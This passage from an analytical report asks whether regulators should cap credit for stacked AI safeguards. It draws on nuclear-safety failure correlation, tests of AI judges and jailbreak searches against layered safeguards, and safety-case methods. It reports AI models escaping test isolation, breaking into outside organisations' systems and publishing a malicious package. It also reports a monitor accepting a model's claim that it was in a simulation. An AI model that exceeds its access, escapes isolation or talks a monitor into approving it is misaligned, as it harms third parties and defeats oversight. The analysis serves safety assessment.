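where r is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if both layers fail on exactly the same demands. It can also be negative, if each layer tends to catch what the other misses. For two layers that each fail on 1 demand in 100, the identity gives these results.

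| Correlation r | Chance that both fail | Compared with multiplication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | the same |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 times worse |
| 0.1 | 1 in 920 | 11 times worse |
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 50 times worse |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 times worse |

Here, a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the benefit of the second layer, although it would look negligible in most statistical work. The effect is about the same as when a tenth of hardware failures have a shared cause.

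Stronger layers can tolerate even less correlation. For two equally good layers, the joint failure rate is double the product once their correlation r is about as large as either layer's probability of failure on demand (pfd). Two layers that each fail 1 in 10,000 times would therefore need a correlation below about 0.0001 to keep their joint failure rate near the product of 1 in 100 million. Measuring a correlation that small requires testing for joint failures, and demonstrating a joint rate of 1 in 100 million at 99% confidence takes 460 million tests without a joint failure. Checking independence this way takes as many tests as testing the whole stack directly, so multiplying the layers' failure rates doesn't reduce the testing needed. Most of the evidence for independence therefore has to come from knowing how the layers work.

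Without that knowledge, the safe claim for a pair is the pfd of its better layer, because the two layers cannot fail together more often than the better one fails.

### Why separately written programs fail together

In the 1980s many engineers hoped to get independence by having separate teams write the same program. A computer would run all the versions and follow the majority, or raise an alarm if two versions disagreed. Airbus already ran two separately written programs in the slat and flap controls of its A310. In 1986 Knight and Leveson properly tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

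Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a trusted reference program.

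Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight of them failed. Even if every program had failed on 1% of cases, which is worse than any of them did, only about one such experiment in 5,000 would include a case on which eight programs failed, assuming independence. The programs may have failed together because the students who wrote them found the same parts of the problem difficult. When the researchers asked in a questionnaire which parts had caused the most difficulty, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

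Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out what follows if some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. The average of θ over the operational profile is the pfd of an average program, p. Two programs that come from separate programmers both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so

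joint failure = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input that occurs is equally hard. Otherwise, programs from separate teams fail together more often than multiplying their failure probabilities predicts.

Suppose 1 demand in 100 is hard, a tenth of programmers write programs that fail on every hard demand, and all programs handle the other demands correctly. The average program then has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000. For two programs written independently, multiplying the average pfds gives 1 in a million, but both programs fail on an average of 1 demand in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

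Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own hard inputs, and the extra term becomes the covariance between an input's difficulty for one method and its difficulty for the other. If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and both methods fail together less often than the product of their failure rates. This gain comes from using methods that tend to fail on different inputs, so keeping the teams apart is not enough.

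### How Sizewell B reached 1 in 10 million

The British answer was to pair a computer with a different kind of system. The protection at Sizewell B needed a combined probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10 million. The computer-based primary system contributed 1 in 1,000 and a secondary system 1 in 10,000. According to ONR's guide to computer-based systems, the justification relied on the claim that the secondary system was simple hardware.

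By the identity, a correlation of about 0.0003 would double the combined figure. No practical test could rule out a correlation that small, so the engineers had to argue from the design. The secondary system has no program, so it cannot contain the same programming error as the primary, and its simple circuits have few enough states to examine thoroughly. Both systems could still fail from a shared cause, such as an earthquake or a kind of fault that neither design team thought of. If the primary system failed every time the secondary one did, the combined pfd would be 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the claimed figure.

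ONR says it "remains an open question despite significant research" whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent enough for their failure probabilities to be multiplied. It therefore expects the second system to be simple hardware.

An operator can still propose two different computers as a special case. Each must pass the usual two-legged assessment. The operator also needs an independent study of everything that could make the two fail together, a review of precedents and research, and a plan to revisit the case as knowledge improves. The same procedure applies to combining a protection computer with an ordinary control computer. The guide gives no figure for this route, so the credit depends on how the inspectors judge the argument.

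### AI layers on a fixed set of test cases

AI agents act by calling tools such as a command line, and developers can place a series of checks in front of each call. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured whether such checks fail on the same actions. The checks should block 560 of the 1,119 proposed actions in the main test set, such as commands that destroy data or expose passwords. One check is a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The others are judges, which are language models that read the action and decide whether to allow it.

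| Pair | Miss rates alone | Product | Measured together | Correlation r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 0.43 |
| Fixed rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | −0.02 |

The correlations in the last column follow from the identity. Yang also converts each result into the number of independent layers that would do equally well. This number is ln P / ln g, where P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The two judges are equivalent to 1.3 independent layers, and the rules with a judge to 2.1. Four judges are equivalent to only about 1.65, on a strict count that treats an action as missed if a judge merely refers it to a human.

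How referred actions are counted matters for any safety case that includes human review. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. It misses 1.4% of dangerous actions if the reviewer stops all 47, but 9.8% if nobody reviews them.

Using a second judge from another company hardly helped. When Yang added a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, its misses overlapped with those of the OpenAI and Anthropic judges about as much as the Anthropic judges' misses overlapped with one another. Littlewood and Miller's model predicts this if the companies are separate teams using much the same method.

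A layer's own accuracy was also a poor guide to what it added to the stack. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the strict count, but a stack with the original rules and three judges caught nothing more when they were added, because the judges already caught the actions the new rules covered. A developer could therefore accurately report an improved rule layer when the stack as a whole was no safer.

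The result for the rules and a judge is encouraging but does not prove that they fail independently. With only seven joint misses, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be nearly double the product. No pair of rules and judge met Yang's main criterion for independence. A layer that does fail independently of its partner may still catch only about half of what the partner misses. The rules, for example, missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set that covered subjects outside their scope, such as cloud identity.

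A regulator who doesn't know which kind of pair it is assessing has good reason to prefer ONR's limit of about 1 in 10 for a group of weak computer systems over multiplication. The limit would be about twice too cautious for the two judges and eight times too cautious for the rules with a judge, so the better combination would lose more credit. Multiplication would be about right for the rules with a judge, but nearly five times too optimistic for the two judges.

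However, people and language models wrote these test cases, so they aren't a sample of real demands, and the limit isn't always cautious. Yang also ran the rules and three judges on another team's collection of risky commands. Of the 558 that every judge assessed, the rules failed to stop 431 and the best judge failed to stop 336. At least 209 (431 + 336 − 558), or 37%, must therefore have got past both, so a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10 would have been almost four times too optimistic.

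### AI layers under attack

No attacker adapted to the checks in that study, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Alotaibi and Ahmed did include an attacker. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, and used an automated search to find a working prompt for each of 100 harmful requests. The search had information about which safeguard it faced. The safeguards were a separate guard classifier, two text filters, two probes that read the model's internal state, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that answers several altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote.

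With an attacker present, there are three ways to ask whether layers fail together, and the answers can differ.

| Question | What the attacker faces | What the answer is good for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are the same harmful requests obtainable past both safeguards? | Each safeguard separately, with a new prompt for each | Finding subjects where protection is weak |
| Does the same prompt get past both? | One prompt that goes to both | The correlation r in the identity |
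| How often does an attack on the whole stack succeed? | The assembled system | Estimating what the stack really stops |

An attacker might get a request past a text filter by wrapping it in fluent prose, and past a guard classifier by disguising its purpose, yet there may be no single prompt that gets it past both. The correlation between separate attacks on the two safeguards, whether high or low, therefore does not establish whether the stack will hold.

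When the search attacked each safeguard separately, the correlations among the six safeguards other than the guard ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because most of the correlation arose from some harmful requests being easier to make the model answer than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack three times on the model with no safeguards, the results correlated at 0.62 on average. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.03, which is well within the noise. Adjusting for the differences between requests removed 71% of the correlation.

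The correlation of 0.62 is too high to conclude that the safeguards are independent, but the experiment cannot attribute it to how any two safeguards work. Yang compares the judges with an earlier range of 0.30 to 0.75 from the same research group. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that an earlier version of their work let separate searches share random choices, which could make two safeguards look alike when only the attacks were alike. They have since run the searches separately.

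When every safeguard received the same 800 attack prompts, four of the seven let almost all of them through. Two of these four blocked nothing, so their failures had a correlation of exactly 1, both with each other and with having no safeguard. A developer could mistake that correlation for a shared blind spot, when neither safeguard was doing anything.

Developers often measure layers one at a time and combine the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this by counting the requests on which every layer had failed in its own test, then attacked the assembled stack to check the estimate. For the six safeguards without the guard, the estimated bypass rate was 47%, but the actual rate was 57%. The strongest of the six had a bypass rate of 65% by itself, so the other five added about 7 percentage points of protection rather than the estimated 17. Multiplying the six bypass rates would have given an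 even lower estimate, about 14%, partly because the product counts the underlying model's own refusals six times.

The same thing happened with Llama-2, which refuses more readily. The estimated attack success rate against the six safeguards was 1.3%, but the attack on the assembled stack succeeded 6.3% of the time.

They attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but some of it probably comes from luck in the search. If an attack succeeds on 74% of requests in each of two runs, and the correlation between runs is 0.62, it will succeed in both runs on only about 67% of requests. Combining two separate tests therefore makes the attack look 7 points weaker even if neither test includes a safeguard. The gaps for the four pairs of safeguards were 7 to 9 points, so luck could explain most of them. The estimate is still wrong, because a developer who combines separate tests will make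 the same error whatever the cause. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

Interactions between safeguards are easier to see on harmless requests. Tested separately, the seven safeguards each refused between 8% and 39% of 100 harmless prompts. Together they refused 83%, including 23 prompts that none had refused alone. Adding layers can therefore cause more false alarms and give less protection than the separate tests predict.

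With the guard included, the stack's bypass rate was about 2%, compared with 3% for the guard alone. That difference is too small to show whether the other six safeguards contributed anything. The models are also small and old, so the percentages may not apply to the systems that companies run in 2026. The problem with the method still applies to those systems, since finding out what a stack stops requires attacking the whole stack.

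### Training methods with the same weaknesses

Besides checks around a model, developers rely on several training methods to make the model itself behave well, and those are harder to test separately. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven such methods by argument instead. They listed seven conditions that could defeat a method, such as a model only pretending to share its developers' aims, and judged which methods each condition would affect.

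Three methods that fit easily into current training turned out to share almost all their weaknesses. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. The second is a variant that uses ratings from another AI. The third is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. A developer who used all three would appear to have three layers of safeguards, but one deceptive model could defeat all three.

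Some combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. Debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, might expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal states directly, might not, but it avoids several of debate's weaknesses, such as collusion between the two AIs. Both could still fail if what the model learned in training led it to behave dangerously in new situations.

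Dung and Mai give the example of ten methods that each fail with a probability of 1 in 10. The probability that all ten fail at once is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, and 1 in 10 if the methods always fail together. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it does not estimate how correlated the failures are. Two methods can share a weakness in theory and still fail on different occasions. But a safety case that multiplied the ten probabilities would assume independence that nobody had measured, and could understate the probability of all ten failing by up to a factor of a billion.

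### What could play the part of simple hardware

If AI judges from different companies share blind spots, the most useful extra layer is probably one that uses no AI.

| Barrier | Example | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules | A filter blocks commands that delete a database | An attacker rewords the command, or nobody wrote a rule for it |
| Access limits | The agent has no password for the database | Someone leaves a password where the agent can find it |
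| Network isolation | The agent's machine has no route to the internet | Someone misconfigures it, or the agent exploits a software flaw |
| Physical controls | A mechanical stop keeps a valve within a safe range | Someone sets the stop in the wrong place |

A persuasive prompt has no effect on a mechanical stop or a missing cable. Fixed rules are more like the AI layers, because their input is still text that an attacker may control.

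These barriers suit agents better than chatbots. An agent needs a password, a connection or a machine before it can do much damage, and a developer can withhold all of these. A chatbot's contribution to misuse is complete once it has explained, for example, how to culture a pathogen. Other people control most of the remaining barriers, such as limits on who can buy the materials. A developer can vet its customers to guard against this kind of misuse, but it may have nothing comparable to the secondary system at Sizewell B.

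Ordinary barriers fail too, as several incidents in 2026 showed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations while being tested on their hacking ability. Another company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. In one case Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January.

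The tests left out the cyber safeguards that come with the company's products, because the aim was to measure what the models could do. Only the isolation and the models' own training remained to prevent harm. The isolation failed systematically, since an open connection lets through every attempt until someone closes it. The two layers also shared a cause of failure, because the mistake about the connection made the instructions false, which gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

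The models' training should still have worked as a safeguard. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model continued until the evidence was unambiguous.

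Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation, so the model and the monitor would have failed together. But the classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents first reported. An AI layer would therefore have stopped what a misconfigured simple barrier let through, which is an argument for having both kinds of layer.

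The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, not a connection left open, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Isolation that depends on complex software is not like simple hardware, especially if the model inside is good at finding flaws. During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats that case separately because the model was not isolated from the internet.

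The main advantage of a simple barrier is that people can check it. A short program can try to reach the internet from inside the test machine, and it either connects or doesn't. Anthropic lists careful checks of every route to the internet before the tests began as one of the measures that might have prevented its incidents.

The credit the barrier deserves depends on how often someone checks it, as with an unnoticed relay fault. Suppose a misconfiguration appears after two years on average and goes unnoticed for six months. The barrier is then down a fifth of the time, so its pfd is about 1 in 5, little better than ONR's default for an unjustified computer. With a daily check, the fault would last half a day on average, and the pfd would fall to about 1 in 1,500. A daily check could not do the same for a classifier, because nobody can list the inputs it has to block.

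## How a ceiling would change an AI safety case

AI developers rarely multiply bypass rates in their published safety arguments. Most of these arguments give no failure probability for the safeguards, so a regulator who introduced a ceiling would often have no figure to apply it to.

### How developers argue that their safeguards are enough

The most detailed numerical argument is in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the case a developer might make for a hypothetical chatbot that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that the chatbot, with its safeguards, does not increase expected harm by more than a set threshold. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and it counts only attempts that last more than two weeks.

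The developer pays testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long they take. The testers face the refusal training and the classifiers together, so the developer doesn't have to multiply separate bypass rates. Account bans are harder to include, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for bypasses. So a different team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to the testers' totals.

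The developer then works out what the delay does to an attacker's chances. If a novice can use Q answers a day, and needs E(r) extra days to get r answers past the safeguards, then

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without them

Safeguards in this model only slow people down, so their value depends on how many attackers give up. Suppose 100 novices make an attempt each year, and 60 days of work with an unprotected AI model gives a novice a 5% chance of success. If half of them would work that long, about 2.5 succeed each year. Now suppose safeguards add 60 days to the work needed for the same chance, and only one novice in ten would work for 120 days. Then about 0.5 succeed. This calculation doesn't use a bypass rate, yet it gives a fivefold reduction, equivalent to a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 5.

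Much of the input is expert judgement about how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage a success would do. Expert judgement is also the only evidence listed for some important claims, such as that the test requests resemble real ones. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a complete failure, in which someone releases a universal bypass and the safeguards stop working. With their example figures, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, and the developer promises to respond within one month. During that time the developer claims no credit for the classifiers or the refusal training. It relies on noticing the bypass and fixing it or restricting access. This works because attempts to cause harm take months, and they leave harms that an attacker can cause quickly as an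 open problem.

Real developers mostly describe risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rates the risk of its models helping someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". The protections for its stronger models include classifiers, a bounty for bypasses, vetting of customers who want an exemption from the classifiers, and searches for bypasses in circulation. The rating is a judgement about all these measures together, with no figure for what each contributes. The standard Anthropic set itself in May 2025 was also verbal. It required protections that made the company robust to persistent attempts at misuse.

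Developers can still use verbal arguments to claim a lot of credit for a layer. After a researcher reported getting past Fable 5's restrictions, Anthropic replied that its most important safeguards are separate from the model, so overcoming the model's refusals does not disable them, according to SecurityWeek. That is a good reason to think the classifiers keep running, but they may not catch a request that has already fooled the model, because the same disguise may work on both.

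*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. The median score was 18%. No company proved that its safeguards against misuse were good enough to meet its own thresholds. NVIDIA argued that safeguards at several points ensure that if one layer fails, "others remain effective". Stelling and colleagues objected that NVIDIA gave no reason to think its layers would be sufficient.

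In one example, NVIDIA scores the risk of disinformation at 49 out of 64, and at 5 once a control blocks toxic prompts. If the scores are proportional to risk, which NVIDIA does not establish, this credits one filter with reducing risk roughly tenfold. ONR allows about that much credit for a whole group of minor computer systems.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people a year make a serious attempt to misuse a model, where an attempt is one person's whole campaign, not a single message. Suppose also that everyone who gets past the safeguards succeeds. If the safety target is 0.01 successes a year, or one per century, the safeguards together need a pfd of 1 in 100,000. The developer has three safeguards, and each had a bypass rate of 1% when tested alone.

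| Credit the regulator allows | pfd of the three together | Successes a year | Compared with the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The three measured rates multiplied | 1 in a million | 0.001 | 10 times better |
| ONR's limit for one computer-based system, applied to all three together | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 times worse |
| Each safeguard capped at 1 in 10, then multiplied | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 100 times worse |
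| The measured rate of one safeguard | 1 in 100 | 10 | 1,000 times worse |
| All three together capped at 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 10,000 times worse |

Every row uses the same safeguards, so whether the case passes depends entirely on the rule for combining them. The results differ by a factor of 100,000 across the rows.

A cap on each safeguard leaves a loophole. If no layer can claim a failure rate below 1 in 10, a developer could still meet the target by installing five layers, even if all five were near copies of one classifier. A cap on the whole group closes the loophole, but it also removes any credit for adding a second safeguard that really is different.

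Testing the whole stack directly would settle the matter, but it would take too long. Supporting a pfd of 1 in 100,000 at 99% confidence takes about 460,000 campaigns without a successful attack. If each lasts two weeks, the shortest attempt that Clymer and colleagues count, one tester would need almost 18,000 years. Even the 1% claim for a single safeguard would take about 18 years. Automated attackers are faster, but someone would have to show that they are as good as the people they replace. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic accepts that it may in future face attackers more sophisticated than its bug bounty and other current tests can simulate.

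The 1-in-a-million figure also holds only if the safeguards are running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms. If 1% of the attempts in the example came through a route like this and nothing else stopped them, 10 would succeed each year, however good the classifiers were elsewhere. A developer who claims 1 in a million must therefore be sure that fewer than one attempt in a million finds an unprotected route. A cap of 1 in 10 leaves far more room for such mistakes.

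### Where the missing reduction could come from

With all three safeguards capped together at 1 in 10, the developer has to find another 10,000-fold reduction. Four tenfold reductions would be enough.

| Measure added | Successes a year, if each measure cuts the remainder tenfold | Evidence for a reduction that large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | |
| Identity checks and restricted access | 10 | Weak |
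| A less capable model | 1 | Moderate for an effect, weak for its size |
| Barriers outside the AI system | 0.1 | Moderate for some weapons, weak for others |
| Faster detection and response | 0.01 | Weak |

Identity checks are attractive because they reduce the number of attempts. Anthropic does something similar when it releases one model in two forms and limits the less restricted one to selected users. But the benefit depends on how good the checks are. The Next Web reports that outside vendors vetted the 50,000 contractors, and that many of these vendors could not have screened out people at even the lowest threat level Anthropic uses for these weapons. Clymer and colleagues would have a test team try to evade the checks. The team could not legally try everything a criminal would, such as using a stolen identity, so experts would have to estimate the rest.

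The evidence on model capability comes from an Anthropic experiment that gave people two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Both models had their safeguards removed. The weaker model helped less. However, the scores are for written plans, and every plan made with Opus 4 contained critical failures, so nobody can convert the scores into a tenfold difference in successful attacks. Developers can also try to remove only the dangerous knowledge from a model, but Clymer and colleagues note that researchers have found ways around current methods for making a model forget it, and that leaving the material out of the training data may not work either.

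Barriers outside the AI system include controls on materials and the practical difficulty of laboratory work. Anthropic already relies on controls on materials. Its risk report concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because radiological and nuclear ones depend more on access to materials, which a chatbot can't supply. The difficulty of laboratory work is a less certain barrier to biological weapons, since experts disagree about how much hands-on skill an attacker needs. The developer also doesn't control these barriers, and would have to revise its safety case if, for example, a supplier stopped checking its customers.

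Detection and response can only help with bypasses that someone notices, so to cut successes tenfold, the developer has to notice and stop at least nine in ten of the attempts that get through. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including biological misuse. Detection therefore works sometimes, but we can't tell from a list of disrupted operations what share of all operations they were. Anthropic had also planned to monitor conversations afterwards for signs of biological misuse, but reported in February that it had given this less priority because the results were not actionable enough.

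Multiplying these four reductions raises the same problem as multiplying the safeguards. Suppose the identity checks deter 900 of the 1,000 attackers, but only casual ones whom the classifiers would have stopped anyway. The remaining 100 can get past the classifiers, so there are still 100 successes a year, as there would be without the checks. A regulator would have to examine the overlap between measures for every row of the table. The overlap with the classifiers is likely to be smallest for measures that use no AI.

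### Why a ceiling needs a target and a count of attempts

The shortfall of 10,000 times can be calculated only because the example specifies a safety target and a number of attempts. Without them, a developer could accept a ceiling of 1 in 10 and still describe the risk as very low, and nobody could show that the description was wrong.

Most developers have published neither. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies expresses the risk it will tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. Some define the severity, including xAI (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) and OpenAI (thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). But a target also has to include how often such an event is acceptable. None of the companies scored above 10% on setting measurable thresholds for safeguards, such as a maximum bypass rate.

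Some of the targets developers use would make a ceiling irrelevant. In its risk report, Anthropic assesses the risk across the industry if every developer behaved as it does, and the risk its own models add to what other developers' models already pose. If a competitor's model gives the same help with no safeguards, the added risk is close to zero whatever the regulator assumes about Anthropic's classifiers. A ceiling can affect only the industry-wide assessment.

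The number of attempts is just as important and harder to check. With the group capped at 1 in 10 and no other measures, the developer in the example would meet its target if it could argue for one serious attempt every ten years instead of 1,000 a year. Anthropic notes that terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons have been rare so far, but the past rate is a poor guide if AI makes attempts easier. The operations a developer detects give only a minimum for the number of attempts, and the people most likely to succeed are the hardest to recognize as attackers in its logs.

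A ceiling would move much of the argument from the quality of the safeguards to the number of people trying to defeat them. That may still be an improvement, because regulators and intelligence agencies can make their own estimates of how many attackers there are, whereas outsiders usually know less than the developer about its classifiers. But if a regulator set a ceiling and let the developer choose the target and the number of attempts, the developer could reach almost any conclusion it wanted.

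### Ceilings in a case without numbers

A regulator could also limit safeguard credit by setting rules for how a safety case is structured. The simplest rule would forbid any safety case that rests on learned safeguards alone. ONR has a comparable rule that, for the most important safety functions, at least one of several diverse systems should not be computer-based.

Such a rule would significantly change current safety cases. In Anthropic's February report, the measures that stop dangerous answers from reaching ordinary users are trained refusals and classifiers, both of which are learned. Vetting applies to customers who want the classifiers switched off. Anthropic would have to argue that its response to bypasses and the barriers outside its systems would keep the risk low when the learned safeguards fail.

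A developer could satisfy the rule on paper, though, with a usage policy that prohibits weapons work. Such a policy isn't a learned component, but it stops nobody who is willing to break it. A better rule would require the developer to assume that every learned safeguard has failed and show that risk stays acceptable for a set period. The simulation by Clymer and colleagues is a test of this kind. A regulator would have to choose the period carefully, because a criminal who wants help with a cyber attack may need only an afternoon, and Clymer and colleagues describe their own figure of one month as arbitrary.

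Limiting the words that developers may use is less promising. A regulator could bar developers from concluding that the risk is "very low" when their safety case rests mainly on learned safeguards. But developers have no shared definition of the phrase, and a company could comply by changing its risk scale without changing its safeguards.

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) proposes a minimum standard rather than a ceiling: no known or easily discovered bypass should reliably produce usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyber attacks. A model that fails is clearly not well enough protected. FAR.AI says that passing does not guarantee security and that a full safety case needs much more risk modelling. The standard therefore gives a developer no particular amount of credit for passing, but without a ceiling, a developer could still present a pass as strong evidence of safety.

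### Stating the doubt openly

A regulator could ask how confident the developer is in the argument for a claim, instead of capping the claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on part of a case about cyber misuse. The part had seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in that part, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 5% doubt split seven ways leaves about 0.7% each. They think this would be very hard to reach, especially where a component depends on predicting the future, and a full case has many more components. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues rests on about ten basic claims. If confidence in each claim were 95% and the doubts were independent, confidence in the whole case would be only about 60%.

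Barrett and colleagues distinguish the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. A developer could claim that its model poses no cyber risk, which would be hard to believe, or that the chance of a billion-dollar attack is at most 1% a year. They suggest that the second, weaker claim may deserve more confidence.

In the worked example, suppose the developer claims 1 in a million and an assessor has a 5% doubt about the argument. The assessor should expect about 50 successful attacks a year if the safeguards would stop nothing when the argument is wrong, and about 5 if they would still stop nine attackers in ten. Both are far above the target of 0.01. Even on the more generous assumption, the assessor would need to be about 99.99% confident in the argument for the case to meet the target. If the assessor states the doubt honestly, the case therefore fails almost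 as badly as it does under the ceiling.

Unlike a ceiling, this approach lets the developer see which doubt matters most and work on it. But the confidence figures are themselves judgements, so a developer under pressure could raise one from 95% to 99% without running another test, but could not raise a fixed ceiling. Barrett and colleagues tried to make the estimates easier to reproduce by having language models play a panel of experts who revise their answers in rounds. This may make the numbers consistent, but the models could share the same mistaken assumption, much as AI judges from different companies missed many of the same dangerous commands.

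Barrett and colleagues used the Assurance 2.0 method, which Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in a 2020 paper of the same name. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to record "defeaters", or specific reasons a claim might be wrong, and what was done about each. In the worked example, one defeater would be that some traffic never reaches the classifiers. The developer could answer it with an inventory of every route to the model, which an assessor could check.

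*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that Bloomfield and Rushby, who do not think one number can capture confidence, look separately at the support for a claim, the active search for reasons against it, and the doubts that remain. Someone has to accept those remaining doubts before the case is complete. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) covers a simpler method, which counts how many of the recorded defeaters the developer has resolved, for instance eight out of ten. The count does not measure how serious the other two are, and a developer can improve it by recording and resolving trivial defeaters.

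Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) applied these ideas to autonomous systems with learned components. Their templates start with a level of confidence in the claim, such as one from a statistical test, and then adjust it for doubts about the assumptions. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the adjustment method as very much a research topic and expect it to be qualitative in many situations. For now, a regulator could use recorded doubts to decide what evidence to ask for, but not to produce a dependable figure. A ceiling is cruder, but it doesn't need a theory of how doubts combine.

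### Claims that the model is not capable enough

Some safety cases claim no credit for safeguards, because the developer argues that the model could not cause the harm even without them. A ceiling on safeguard credit would not affect these cases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls them inability safety cases and separates them from cases that rely on safeguards.

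Inability arguments are becoming harder to make. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons. Its February 2026 report still used an inability argument for the risk that AI would automate research and dangerously accelerate it. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out the ability of an entry-level researcher. But none of the 16 technical staff Anthropic asked thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months.

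METR, the outside evaluator, objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the argument overlooked the chance that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that by August Anthropic was less confident in its own assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

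A ceiling would give developers a strong reason to keep claiming inability for as long as possible. A developer needs no safeguard credit while it can claim inability, but once it can't, it may have to find a 10,000-fold reduction from other measures. An inability claim can also hide as much risk as an uncapped safeguard claim. Suppose the developer in the worked example used no safeguards and was 99% sure that its model could not help an attacker. If the other 1% meant that all 1,000 attempts succeeded, the expected number of successes would be 10 a year, 1,000 times the target. A regulator who capped safeguard credit would need to examine inability claims at least as strictly, or developers would make overoptimistic inability claims instead.

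## Whether regulators should set a ceiling, and in what form

A regulator could limit credit for AI safeguards in at least six ways, each with its own requirements and loophole.

| Rule | What the regulator needs | Easiest way round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No credit without independent assessment | Competent assessors with access to the safeguards | Commission several assessments and submit the kindest |
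| A cap on each safeguard | A definition of one safeguard | Split one safeguard into several |
| A cap on all learned safeguards together | A definition of "learned" | Present a learned safeguard as something else |
| A required non-learned barrier for the gravest harms | A list of those harms and a way to test the barrier | Install a barrier that stops nobody |
| A cap stated in attacker effort | An agreed way to measure effort | Hire slow or unskilled testers |
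| Credit that expires | Prompt news of changes and bypasses | Call every change minor, and avoid looking for bypasses |

### How the designs would work

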